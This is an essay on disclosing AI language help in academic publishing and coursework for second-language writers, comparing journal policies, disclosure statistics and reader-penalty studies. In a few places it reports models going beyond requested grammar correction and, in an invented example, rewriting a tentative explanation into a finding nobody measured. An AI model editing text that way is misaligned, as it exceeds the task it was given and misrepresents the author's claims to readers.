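Suppose a Chinese economist studies flood insurance, writes up the results in Chinese and carefully checks a model's English translation. Journal readers lose nothing if the model chose "reluctant" where the economist would have chosen "unwilling", as long as the meaning is right and somebody can answer for the findings. For this kind of language help, accountability is enough. Most researchers seem to agree. In a Nature survey of 5,229 academics, cited by Mirończuk, more than 90% considered AI editing and translation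 acceptable under at least some conditions.

Accountability is not enough if the model also supplied the hypothesis and the interpretation. The economist might be able to defend both, but readers would credit the economist with the model's ideas unless the article explained the model's role. That credit matters because publications help people get jobs and grants.

In a language class, a student can be fully accountable for a text without having learned what the class teaches. One student might explain why each of a model's 60 corrections is right and then make the same mistakes in the next essay. Another might defend every claim in a translated essay without having practised writing English at all. This is a good reason for strict rules in language classes, such as the language policy in Seton Hall University's *Academic Integrity Policy*, which forbids all AI tools, including translators,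 in written and oral work. The same rule would make little sense in an economics journal. Even in a language class, though, a teacher could set an exercise in judging a model's corrections and assess how well students explain them.

The economics essay falls between these cases. If the teacher gives a fifth of the marks for English and the rest for economics, the model that translated the essay did the work for that fifth. It would be unfair to treat the whole essay as the model's work or to give the student full marks for the English. If the course forbids translation, the student has still broken a rule, but the teacher should not conclude that someone else did the economics.

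## Finding the disclosure rule that applies

Writers may have to declare a model's help even when they still do the work themselves. In 2023 the Journal of Second Language Writing published an exchange about whether people would ever agree on how to declare it. In *The affordances and contradictions of AI-generated text*, Warschauer, Tseng and colleagues (2023) called on writers to acknowledge AI use openly. They conceded that no standards existed yet, but predicted that these would "certainly" emerge.

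Pecorari doubted that the obvious need for standards on AI would produce them, because people had been waiting for standards on proofreading since before the internet. When Harwood and two colleagues interviewed people about student proofreading in 2010, they found a lot of uncertainty and a call for more explicit guidance. Thirteen years later there was still no common standard. Pecorari suspected that institutions like categorical rules and dislike admitting that some questions, such as how much a tutor or a critical friend should do, are subjective.

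Warschauer and colleagues also described a student who was surprised to be in trouble over AI when richer classmates regularly paid tutors to edit their work. Pecorari replied that the same thing happens with patchwriting, where a teacher catches one student's copying but doesn't notice a tutor's work for another student. A disclosure rule that applies only to software does not address this difference in treatment, because students may not have to declare a tutor's help.

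Three years on, Warschauer and colleagues were right about the general duty to disclose AI use. Journals now agree that AI cannot be an author, and nearly all those with a rule want authors to declare its use. But publishers still disagree about whether a writer has to declare help with grammar and style, the help L2 writers are most likely to want, so Pecorari was right about AI use that resembles proofreading.

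### What journals agree on

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields in a standard ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use and 1,529 had no rule that the researchers could identify. Another 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, which would bring the share to about 85%. The researchers used language models for much of the sorting, so a few journals may be in the wrong group, but the majority is so large that this would hardly change the result.

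Journals outside the top quarter may be further behind. *Generative AI and the future of writing for publication* (Moorhouse, Consoli and Curle, 2025) cites a 2024 report that only 24% of the top 100 academic publishers gave explicit guidance on generative AI. It also cites a count in which 87% of leading scientific journals had guidance but only 43% had specific criteria for disclosure.

Two bodies influenced many of these rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers in every field, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE's *Media enquiry* page dates this position to 13 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) similarly reasons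 in *Use of AI by Authors* that chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. This is part of a section on AI that ICMJE (2026) added to its recommendations in January.

A weak point in the argument from responsibility is that in very large collaborations, often no human can answer for the whole paper, as Levy (2025) notes in an objection Mirończuk discusses. If human authors need not meet that standard, it is a poor reason to exclude a model from authorship. Mirończuk answers that each human author can at least defend the claims in their own part, whereas a model cannot understand or defend any claim.

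A chatbot's inability to take responsibility is a stronger argument against naming it as an author than doubts about whether it can understand or defend the work. Whether a model understands anything is disputed, and a chatbot can produce a defence of almost any claim on request. An editor who finds invented data can write to a human author's university, but a chatbot has no employer to investigate it and no career to lose. COPE's arguments about contracts and conflicts of interest also don't depend on how well a model can reason.

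He and Bu mention an exception, the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science at Stanford, which required authors to list an AI as first author. That was an experiment and doesn't give authors permission to do the same elsewhere.

ICMJE and Elsevier, which publishes the Journal of Second Language Writing, both ask authors to state how they used an AI tool. Crediting the tool in the reference list does not replace this statement. ICMJE does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source, and Elsevier tells authors not to cite an AI tool as an author.

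### Bans that ended and an exemption that disappeared

Some of the earliest rules were much stricter. Webster University Library quotes an editorial from 26 January 2023 in which Science announced that text generated by ChatGPT or any other AI tool "cannot be used in the work". Science said that breaking the rule would be scientific misconduct, no different from plagiarism. Read literally, the rule banned even using a chatbot to correct grammar, because a chatbot that corrects a paragraph generates the whole paragraph again.

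The ban lasted less than ten months. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), the Science journals lifted it on 16 November 2023 and began to accept AI as a writing aid if authors disclosed it. The editors said they had started with "a very restrictive stance" while they waited to see what scientists would find acceptable. They also cited changes by the ICMJE and other editors' organisations.

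The old rule still circulates. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* states that Science completely bans AI-generated text. It then describes the journal's requirement to disclose the full prompt, which would make little sense under a complete ban. The guide is undated, but it mentions guidance from December 2023, so this part was already out of date when the university wrote it. An L2 author who relied on it might pay for an editor or give up on the journal unnecessarily.

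Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, moved in the opposite direction on language help. On two older pages, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, it told authors that AI-assisted copy editing "does not need to be declared". Under the current version, *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, it "should be declared". An author who learned the old rule from a supervisor could now unknowingly break the new one.

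Elsevier has widened what authors may do with AI. The Peer Review, a journal about writing centres, modelled its rules on those of Elsevier's Journal of Second Language Writing. *TPR Policy On Author Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Programs including ChatGPT* quotes wording that allowed AI to "improve readability and language" but not to take over tasks such as interpreting data. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), updated in June, also lets authors use AI to summarise literature, look for research gaps and generate ideas, as long as it does not replace their own thinking.

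### Six sets of rules compared

TESOL, the international association of English language teachers, recognises in its *Information for Authors* that AI is useful for tasks such as paraphrasing and proofing. It requires TESOL Press authors to disclose every use.

| Rule | Can AI be an author? | What to declare | Where | Is language correction exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, medicine | No, because it cannot be responsible for the work | Whether the author used AI, and how | Cover letter and manuscript | No |
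| COPE, all fields | No, because it cannot take responsibility or manage legal agreements | AI use in writing, images or data | Methods or a similar section | No |
| Springer Nature, including Nature | No, because it cannot be accountable | Any use, including copy editing | AI Use Declaration at the end; research uses also in Methods | No |
| Science, as Times Higher Education reported in November 2023 | No | The tool, its version and the full prompt | Cover letter and acknowledgements, with details in Methods | No exemption reported |
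| Elsevier, including the Journal of Second Language Writing | No, because only people can approve and answer for a paper | The tool, the purpose and how far the author oversaw it | A separate statement before the references | Yes, for basic grammar, spelling and punctuation |
| TESOL Press | No | Every use, with the tool's name | At submission | No |

Where the statement goes often depends on whether AI helped with the research or with the manuscript. Moorhouse and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to comment on their draft interview questions. This was part of the research, so they describe it in their methodology and quote the prompt. If the same model had corrected the English in their article, Elsevier would have wanted that in the separate statement. COPE would accept disclosure of either use in the Methods section.

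Smaller journals sometimes ask for more detail. Language@Internet, a linguistics journal, asks authors to disclose AI use both to the editors and in a published statement after the main text. It suggests that authors name the model and version, describe the settings or prompts, and state AI's role, such as "copyeditor".

Disclosure rules are less uniform in computing. Mirończuk cites research by Nahar and colleagues (2025), who found that computer science conferences differed in whether they had an AI policy, what authors had to disclose and how restrictive the policy was. Researchers in this field often resubmit a rejected paper to another conference, where the original disclosure statement may not meet the rules.

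The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) sorts the ways authors use AI so that publishers can base their rules on the same categories. The association, which represents academic publishers, leaves each publisher to decide what to allow and what authors must declare. Authors may therefore soon find that publishers apply different rules to the same categories.

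Researchers in applied linguistics have developed their own habits for disclosing AI use. *Emerging conventions in GenAI disclosure* (2026), published in *Applied Linguistics Review*, examines the disclosure statements in the field's articles. Many authors added a clause saying that they had reviewed the text and took responsibility for it, much like Elsevier's suggested wording. This is some of the best evidence for Warschauer and colleagues' prediction, but researchers can agree on the wording of a declaration more easily than on when to make one.

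### Where correcting becomes rewriting

In this invented example, a biologist writing in a second language has written the discussion section of an article about fish larvae. It includes these sentences: "The larvae in warm water was leaving the nest earlier. It may be because of low oxygen. But we did not measure the oxygen." The biologist could get three kinds of help from a model.

| Help | Result |
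|---|---|
| Correcting | The larvae in warm water were leaving the nest earlier. It may be because of low oxygen. But we did not measure the oxygen. |
| Smoothing | Larvae in warm water left the nest earlier, possibly because of low oxygen, although we did not measure oxygen levels. |
| Rewriting | Larvae in warm water left the nest earlier because oxygen levels had fallen, an effect that future studies should examine. |

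Elsevier doesn't require a declaration for basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, so the biologist doesn't need to declare the correction. It does require one for "substantive changes to sentence structure". The smoothed version makes the same claims as the original but turns three sentences into one, so the biologist should declare it if the model edited the rest of the section in the same way.

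Elsevier's policy is not entirely clear even about the correction. In one place it exempts basic *checks*, which would cover a correction by Claude. In another it exempts basic *tools*, such as the spelling and grammar checkers in a word processor, and explains that the policy is about tools that can generate content, which include Claude whatever the biologist asks it to do. The exemption for checks is probably the better guide, because it appears in the main rule on disclosure, but a cautious author would declare the correction.

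Springer Nature uses a traffic-light system based on risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) rates polishing the language green, meaning low risk, and "extensive copy editing or writing support" amber, which requires more oversight. The smoothed version could be either. The publisher's guidance asks authors to declare AI copy editing in both cases, so the colour mainly affects how carefully the biologist has to check the result.

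The rewritten version is a problem under any of these rules, even if the AI use is declared. The biologist suggested low oxygen as a possible explanation, and the model turned it into a finding about something nobody measured. Under Springer Nature's system, presenting a model's conclusion as one's own is red, meaning not permitted. All the publishers also hold authors responsible for errors that a model introduces.

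Elsevier has a separate rule for translation. If the biologist had drafted the section in Portuguese and had a model translate it, the article would need a declaration, and someone who knows both languages and the science should check the English. Springer Nature's list of green uses includes "Translation, structuring or clarifying reviewer comments", which could mean translating anything or only reviewer comments. A sentence clarifying this would help L2 authors.

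Elsevier also exempts specialist assistive technology that people with disabilities use only for accessibility. L2 writers have no such exemption. A second language is not a disability, but the exemption shows that Elsevier considers why someone needs help when it decides what they must declare.

### Whether language help should need a declaration

Some researchers would make the biologist's declaration optional. Hosseini et al. (2025) take this position in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, although some of them had argued in 2023 that disclosure should be mandatory. One of their arguments is that people can still separate language help from new content, because a model does what the user asks, whether that is improving grammar and style or writing new sentences.

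But Karpo and Chernodub found that models often go beyond a request for grammar corrections, so a writer can ask for light help in good faith and receive heavier editing. Hosseini and colleagues' argument works better for authors who compare the edited text with their original and reject the changes they did not want.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), whose scheme Mirończuk summarises, suggest a middle way. Writers would have to disclose AI use that was intentional and substantial, could choose whether to disclose uses such as editing and feedback, and would not need to disclose incidental help such as a suggested phrase. The scheme is hard to apply to the biologist's smoothed section. Smoothing is editing, which makes disclosure optional, but the scheme also treats a use as substantial if it directly shapes the text, and smoothing a whole section does that.

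Editors of applied linguistics journals also disagree about disclosure. Moorhouse and colleagues interviewed ten of them in August and September 2024. All ten accepted the use of AI to improve language, partly because English dominates academic publishing. One suggested that authors need not formally declare this use, while another thought it very important for authors to declare AI use. An author could therefore get different answers from two editors in the same field. The researchers recruited the editors through their own contacts, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each view is.

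An author's own judgment about what to disclose may be a poor substitute for a rule. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, described imaginary situations to 727 people and asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use. People who took the reader's point of view thought disclosure more necessary than those who took the writer's. Disclosure also seemed more necessary when AI text went directly into the final version. How hard the writer had worked made no significant difference.

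None of the situations was a journal article, so the study cannot show what a journal should require. It does suggest that the biologist may underestimate how much readers want to know, especially after pasting the smoothed section straight into the manuscript. Spending a week on the original draft would do little to change how much they want to know.

### What the biologist would have to do

Suppose the model smoothed the whole discussion section, and the biologist checked every sentence and restored each "may" that the model had removed. Whether the biologist must declare this depends on the journal. The biologist might well choose a Royal Society journal. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to publish a statement of which elements of the work AI generated, and says that editors and reviewers will judge whether the use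 was appropriate.

| Where the article goes | What the biologist has to do | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A journal that follows ICMJE | Describe the use in the cover letter and in the article | Which section of the article is appropriate |
| Elsevier | Add the separate statement, because the model restructured sentences | How much restructuring is "substantive" |
| Springer Nature | Add an AI Use Declaration at the end | How much detail to give |
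| Royal Society | State which elements AI generated | Whether a smoothed paragraph counts as generated |
| Science, under the November 2023 rule | Name the tool in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and give its version and the full prompt | What to give as the prompt after a long conversation |

A journal's own page can settle some of these questions. The British Columbia Medical Journal follows ICMJE's approach, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology* tells authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter and an acknowledgement section. The biologist submitting there would not have to guess which section ICMJE meant.

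Springer Nature's guidance is harder to follow because parts of it are inconsistent. The answer about copy editing calls only for a declaration, but a list of principles lower on the page requires "tool versions, usage dates, prompts, and the extent of AI contribution". Under one answer, details of manuscript preparation go in the AI Use Declaration, while under another, authors document the use of language models in Methods. For a smoothed discussion section, the answer about the AI Use Declaration is more specific, and the biologist can reasonably follow it. Adding the model's version and the date takes only a few words.

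The Royal Society's word "generated" raises the same problem as the old ban in Science. A model produced every word of the smoothed section, but most of the content and much of the wording came from the biologist. Writing "AI generated the discussion section" would mislead readers, and leaving the section out of the statement would hide something they might want to know. Stating that a model edited the biologist's draft for language would be more accurate.

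If the biologist had asked only for grammar corrections, Elsevier would be the only publisher in the table whose exemption might apply. The others would still expect a declaration or leave the question open. Few published articles contain a declaration, but the biologist should not take that as permission to omit one. ICMJE warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

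These questions are much easier to answer with a record of what happened. Elsevier recommends that authors keep the prompts, the output and evidence of their own edits, such as tracked changes, because an editor may ask for them. A biologist who also saves the original draft can show how much the model changed.

### Coursework, and where to look first

Declaring AI use afterwards may not be enough. At Oxford, a declaration on the last page does not replace prior authorisation. Seton Hall bans AI tools in language courses, so a student who declared an AI-translated essay would be admitting to breaking the rule, although honesty might count in the student's favour.

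Pecorari's doubts apply most strongly to coursework. A journal has one set of instructions for all its authors, but a student may take four courses in the same term, each with different rules. The old uncertainty about proofreading also remains. A university can require students to declare that Claude corrected their articles and prepositions, yet have no clear rule about a flatmate who did the same.

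The best place to start is the narrowest rule, which is in the assignment for a student and in the journal's instructions for a researcher. If that rule does not cover the kind of help in question, the next place to look is the university's or publisher's policy, and then guidance from the discipline's own body, such as ICMJE in medicine, or from COPE if the field has none.

If a narrow rule does not mention AI, the broader rule still applies. For example, Oxford still requires authorisation when an assignment sheet does not mention AI. A teacher's ban on AI for a particular essay applies even if the university generally permits it. If a narrow rule seems to allow something that a broader one forbids, the student should ask before relying on the narrow rule.

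Students can easily mistake style guides for rules about what is permitted. Those in languages and the humanities often have the APA or MLA guide open while they write, and may look there first. But they can know how to cite a chatbot without knowing whether the course allows one, or whether they must mention that it corrected their grammar.

The disclosure rules for a single journal can be spread across several pages. TESOL Press has the policy described above, which refers authors to COPE, but TESOL Quarterly also has its own author guidelines. Its publisher, Wiley, issued new guidance in October 2025. According to infoDOCKET's *New Wiley Guidelines Give Researchers Clear Path Forward in Responsible AI Use* (2025), the guidance gives practical examples of when and how to disclose AI use, including for drafting and editing. An author should begin with TESOL Quarterly's guidelines and use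 Wiley's examples to interpret anything unclear in them.

The narrowest rule is worth reading even when it mostly repeats COPE, because it may add limits that COPE's bar on AI authorship doesn't cover. For example, Columbia University Libraries' *AI Policy For Authors*, from another applied linguistics journal, allows AI to improve grammar and readability but not to replace the author's reasoning, interpretation or theoretical framing.

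A doctoral student may need to follow two sets of rules for the same text. If the biologist is writing a thesis at Oxford and plans to publish the discussion section in an Elsevier journal, the university requires authorisation before the model is used on the thesis, and the publisher requires a disclosure statement with the article. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. If either rule is unclear about language correction, the biologist can email the supervisor or the editor, attach a paragraph before and after correction, and keep the reply.

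## Writing a disclosure and what it costs the writer

Journals that want a declaration mostly ask for the name of the tool and model, the date and the purpose, according to *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure* (Claassen, 2026). A reader deciding how far to trust the discussion section also needs to know which parts the model changed, what the biologist checked afterwards and who takes responsibility for the result.

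### What a useful disclosure contains

Here are two statements the biologist could write about the smoothed discussion of fish larvae.

| Statement | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague | The author used AI tools to assist with writing this paper. |
| Precise | The author wrote the Discussion in English, then used Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) on 12 October 2026 to correct its grammar and combine short sentences. The author compared every changed sentence with the draft and restored cautious wording that the model had removed. The author used no AI elsewhere in the article or the research, and takes responsibility for the text. |

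The vague statement would be equally true whether the model had fixed one comma or invented the whole discussion. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had the same problem reading the statements in 160 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Help with "writing this paper" could mean that the model only polished the text or that it also helped with the research.

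A reviewer learns from the precise statement that the model restructured sentences in the section where the biologist interprets the results, and that the biologist looked for the most likely damage, a missing "may". *Disclosure is not documentation*, an article on recording AI use, calls for much the same information: what the author asked the system to do, what material the author supplied, how the author evaluated the output and whether the output influenced the argument. The biologist could cover the last point by adding that the interpretation of the results did not change.

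Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists what a disclosure should contain. The most common answer, given by 71%, was an acceptance of responsibility, and 62% wanted to know how people had overseen the AI. Fewer than half wanted the model's name. Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to sort 13,867 real disclosure statements from two conferences. Only 23% of those at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, accepted responsibility.

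The biologist can write the precise statement only with the right records, and most of them are hard to recreate months later.

| Part of the statement | Record that supports it |
|---|---|
| The author wrote the section first | The draft, saved before the model saw it |
| The model and the date | The saved conversation, or a note made that day |
| The task | The full prompt |
| What changed and what the author restored | The draft, the model's version and the final text, compared side by side |

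A statement can be detailed without being informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. The writers said that the model had helped with grammar and flow but had no part in the ideas, and they accepted full responsibility. The statement included everything the survey respondents wanted, but the writers are unlikely to have all used AI in exactly the same way. The biologist's statement would be false if pasted into another paper, which is a good sign that it describes what happened.

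Mirończuk stresses that even an accurate disclosure statement documents how the author used a model but does not show that the author can defend the claims.

### How few writers disclose

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, measured the gap between use and disclosure in astronomy. They counted 38 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal", in 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026, adjusting for each paper's length. They used papers from before 2020 to estimate how often the words appear without a model, and the 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model to estimate how often they appear with one.

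As an invented example, suppose the words appear 10 times per 10,000 words in unassisted papers and 30 times in assisted ones. If the average for a given year is 20, about half of that year's papers were assisted. The real calculation also allows for differences between branches of astronomy and changes over time. It estimates the share of papers that were assisted but does not identify individual ones.

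Nobody can observe how often astronomers would have used these words in 2025 without language models, so the estimate depends on assumptions. The words were already becoming more common before 2020. An estimated 54% of the 2025 papers show signs of language model use if that rise would have continued, with a statistical margin of eight percentage points either way, and about 80% do if it would have stopped in 2020. Saad and Ting also varied their other assumptions, and the 2025 estimate never fell below 36%. Under the main assumption, the estimate was 20% for 2024 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

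The latest figures are harder to estimate because authors have learned to avoid the telltale words. In 2023 these words were 3.5 times as common in assisted papers as in unassisted ones, but by 2026 they were only 1.5 times as common. A trace of AI use also gives little indication of how much the model helped. An astronomer who had a model correct the grammar of one section counts the same as one who had it draft the paper.

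Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any AI use, or about one for every 66 papers with a trace of it. Nearly all the disclosures gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. To see whether their search had missed any disclosures, the researchers checked 150 papers without a detected one and found none. A check that small cannot rule out missed disclosures in up to 2% of papers, but that would still leave only about one disclosure for every 20 papers with a trace.

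He and Bu found a similar gap across the sciences. They estimated the amount of AI text in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose sharply from 2023, and the growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without an AI policy. This does not prove that the policies failed, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some may have been too recent to affect the papers. Most of the policies also allowed AI use, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce it.

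Disclosure is the fairer test, since most of the policies required it. He and Bu had the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and 76 of them (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when there was about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they may have missed some in separate statements like the one Elsevier asks for.

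AI text increased faster in papers from countries where English is not the main language, and fastest in papers from China. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*. This would be expected if L2 writers were using models for their English, but the evidence is indirect. He and Bu used the location of the authors' institutions, so a Chinese researcher in Boston counts as working in an English-speaking country. They also warn that their method can mistake patterns typical of L2 English for AI text. But a constant error of that kind would raise the estimate in every year, so it would not explain the faster growth after 2022.

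Authors disclose far more often when a conference gives them a place to do it.

| Papers | How authors could disclose | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 submissions | A separate section, which the conference encouraged | 64% |
| EMNLP 2025 accepted papers | A submission checklist or the paper itself | 40% |
| Astronomy papers from 2025 | Varied by journal | 0.81% |
| He and Bu's papers since 2023 | Varied by journal | 0.1% |

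The prompt probably does not explain the whole difference, since computer scientists may also be more relaxed about admitting to AI use. The disclosure rate at an ophthalmology journal falls in between. *Lexical Diffusion* counted disclosures of AI writing help in 28 of the journal's 633 research articles (4.4%) from January 2024 to May 2026. ICLR has since made the section compulsory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements and found none in which the authors claimed to have used no AI.

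### Why writers stay silent

Many writers think they have nothing to disclose. Most of the academics surveyed for *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals* saw no need to report that AI had fixed their grammar. They disagreed about whether to report text that AI had rewritten, and their answers varied with their English-language background. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's study thought that editing for readability rarely needed to be disclosed. Authors who share this view may be breaking a journal's rule without trying to hide anything.

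Other writers expect disclosure to count against them. Reviewers know how to interpret a declaration of competing interests, but *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) argues that they have no agreed way to interpret one about AI. One reviewer may take it as a sign of little effort or weak originality, while another may object to AI on principle. The author cannot know in advance who will review the paper.

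Students face a similar risk with their teachers. Times Higher Education's *Four common arguments acknowledging AI use and why they are wrong* says they are reluctant to acknowledge AI use because guidelines are ambiguous, enforcement is inconsistent and they fear the academic consequences. It adds that a student can satisfy an acknowledgement rule by writing "I did not use AI", even if that is false. Students have more reason to lie in this way if their teacher gives lower marks for declared use.

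L2 authors have a further reason not to disclose. Reviewers judged their English long before ChatGPT, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) cites a study in which abstracts in "native-like" English got higher ratings for scientific quality than less native-like versions with the same content. An author who polishes a paper to avoid that bias may now face another. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025) reports interviews with 14 participants in computer science conferences. Reviewers said they used a ChatGPT-like style as a clue to an author's background, and authors said they removed anything that might reveal them as non-native speakers. For those authors, a statement about language help could reveal the same thing.

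### How readers judge disclosed AI use

Experiments give some support to these fears. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected short essays and stories from 407 people. Some had written alone, some had used ChatGPT to edit their drafts, and some had let it write the first draft. Another 786 people then rated the texts from one to five stars, and about half of them knew how the writer had used ChatGPT. Raters who knew that it had written the first draft gave significantly lower marks to both essays and stories. Knowing that it had only edited the draft lowered their marks less. Raters who were confident in their own writing marked down disclosed AI use the most.

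The writers in that experiment all had English as their primary language. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking whether the penalty depends on who the writer is. They showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article, varying the author's apparent race (Asian, Black or White) and gender, and whether a line said that AI tools had assisted. That line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the penalty did not differ significantly by race or gender.

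The small penalty is reassuring, but the experiment provides little evidence about L2 writers. Readers cannot tell from an Asian name and photograph that the author learned English as a second language, and the article was the same in every version. Because the overall effect was so small, the experiment could also have missed modest differences between groups.

The penalty for disclosing AI use seems to persist in creative writing. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people, who consistently thought less of creative work when they learned that it was made with help from AI. This finding may not carry over to scientific papers, because readers value a story partly as self-expression and few read a paper for that.

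Research readers may be more forgiving of edited text. For Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related field rated three kinds of abstract. Here is their average trust in each, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess its origin | Readers who knew its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
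| Written by people, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew that a model had edited an abstract trusted it about as much as one written entirely by people, but the other group had to guess whether AI was involved, which may have made them suspicious of everything. The result suggests that clearly disclosing AI use is better than leaving readers to wonder about it. It does not show that disclosure is better than saying nothing to readers who had not thought about AI. More than half of the readers in the experiment were fluent L2 speakers of English, but it did not compare L1 and L2 authors.

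Leysen and colleagues tested a disclosure much closer to the biologist's, but on AI reviewers, which conferences have begun to use alongside human ones. They took 150 ICLR submissions and changed only the section on AI use. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, a statement that they had used it for grammar checking and polishing changed the average rating by between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the reviewer. None of these differences was statistically significant. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered the average rating by up to 0.48 points.

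Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. The experiments described here did not test whether readers penalise L2 authors more than L1 authors for the same disclosure, and nobody else has measured this. The fear of an extra penalty is still reasonable, given the older bias against L2 English.

In Fang and colleagues' imaginary situations, when the model had taken the lead, the odds that a writer would call disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than a reader's. If half the readers wanted a disclosure, only about 17% of the writers would think they owed one. By the study's figures, this gap almost disappears when the writer had steered the model towards a definite goal, as the biologist did by asking for particular corrections.

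Readers' odds of wanting disclosure were about twice as high when the writer could not have produced a comparable text without AI. Readers may therefore most want disclosure from the L2 writers who most need help with their English. However, the participants all lived in the United States and were proficient in English, and the situations did not mention the writer's first language.

### Whether to declare routine correction

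Some editors and researchers want authors to disclose all use of AI. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues for declaring "any and all use", precisely enough for readers to tell the author's original draft from the version a model modified. The best evidence for this position is Karpo and Chernodub's finding that models often overcorrect, so an author may sincerely describe a model's changes as correction when a reader would call them rewriting.

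A declaration can also protect the writer. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a detector later flags a paper, a declaration made at submission is evidence of what the author did. This could matter especially to L2 authors, because *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals* found that detection software often flagged abstracts in which GPT-3.5 had only fixed the grammar.

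Hosseini et al. find that the usual reasons for requiring authors to declare language help are too weak. One of these reasons is the need to stop researchers from taking credit for a machine's work. In *AI disclosure maybe it's nunya*, the blogger kellywebbdavies compares language help to translation, which does not change whose ideas a text expresses.

The strongest evidence that readers learn little from these declarations is how common editing with a language model has become. Of the ICLR statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed, 96.5% mentioned editing. If 87% of recent astronomy papers show signs of language-model use, disclosing that a model polished the English hardly distinguishes a paper from the others. Saad and Ting conclude that a stigma on such ordinary use is hard to justify, and that removing it would encourage honesty more than trying to catch people would. They disclose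 that they wrote their own paper and then had Claude Opus 5 edit the prose and grammar throughout.

The same figures weaken the claim that declaring a model's corrections marks someone as an L2 writer. When most authors in a field, including L1 writers, have a model edit their English, readers can infer little about an author's first language from the declaration. They can infer more in a field where few people disclose, as is still the case in most journals.

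Declaring a translation, unlike declaring editing, tells reviewers almost directly that the author did not write the paper in English. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that this could reinforce reviewers' existing biases. But readers also have more reason to want to know about translation, because it can change a claim without the author noticing. The computer scientists rated the need to disclose translation at 3.31 on a five-point scale, compared with less than 2.5 for editing.

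Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language support from reviewers while they assess the paper. The editor could still read the statement and ask someone who knows both languages to check the translation, and the journal could publish the statement with the article. This seems a better compromise than exempting all language help from disclosure, because readers would still get the information after the reviewers had judged the science. It would not help an author whose editor is prejudiced.

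Journals may eventually settle on a common rule. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) reports that the World Conferences on Research Integrity (WCRI), a series of international meetings, have set up a group to develop one. According to a preparatory document (WCRI, 2026), the standard should be no harder to follow for researchers with little institutional support, which would help many L2 authors. The document leaves open which uses authors should disclose.

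## Reading an AI detector's result on second-language writing

When an essay comes with no disclosure of AI use, or one that seems doubtful, a teacher may run it through an AI detector, which estimates from the style of a text whether a language model wrote it. Unlike text-matching software, a detector shows no source. It returns only a label and a score, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can check these against evidence.

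An AI detector's score is easy to misread because its meaning varies between detectors. GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimates the probabilities that a text is human-written, AI-written or a mixture. Turnitin's AI score is the share of the text that its software attributes to AI. A score of 40% could therefore be a probability or a share of the text, and neither is the chance that the student cheated. According to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), Turnitin does not display exact scores from 1% to 19%, because scores that low are more likely to mislead.

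### How detectors work

The simplest detection method measures how predictable the words are. The detector runs the text through a language model, which calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. Language models tend to pick likely words, so a text made up of likely words may have come from one.

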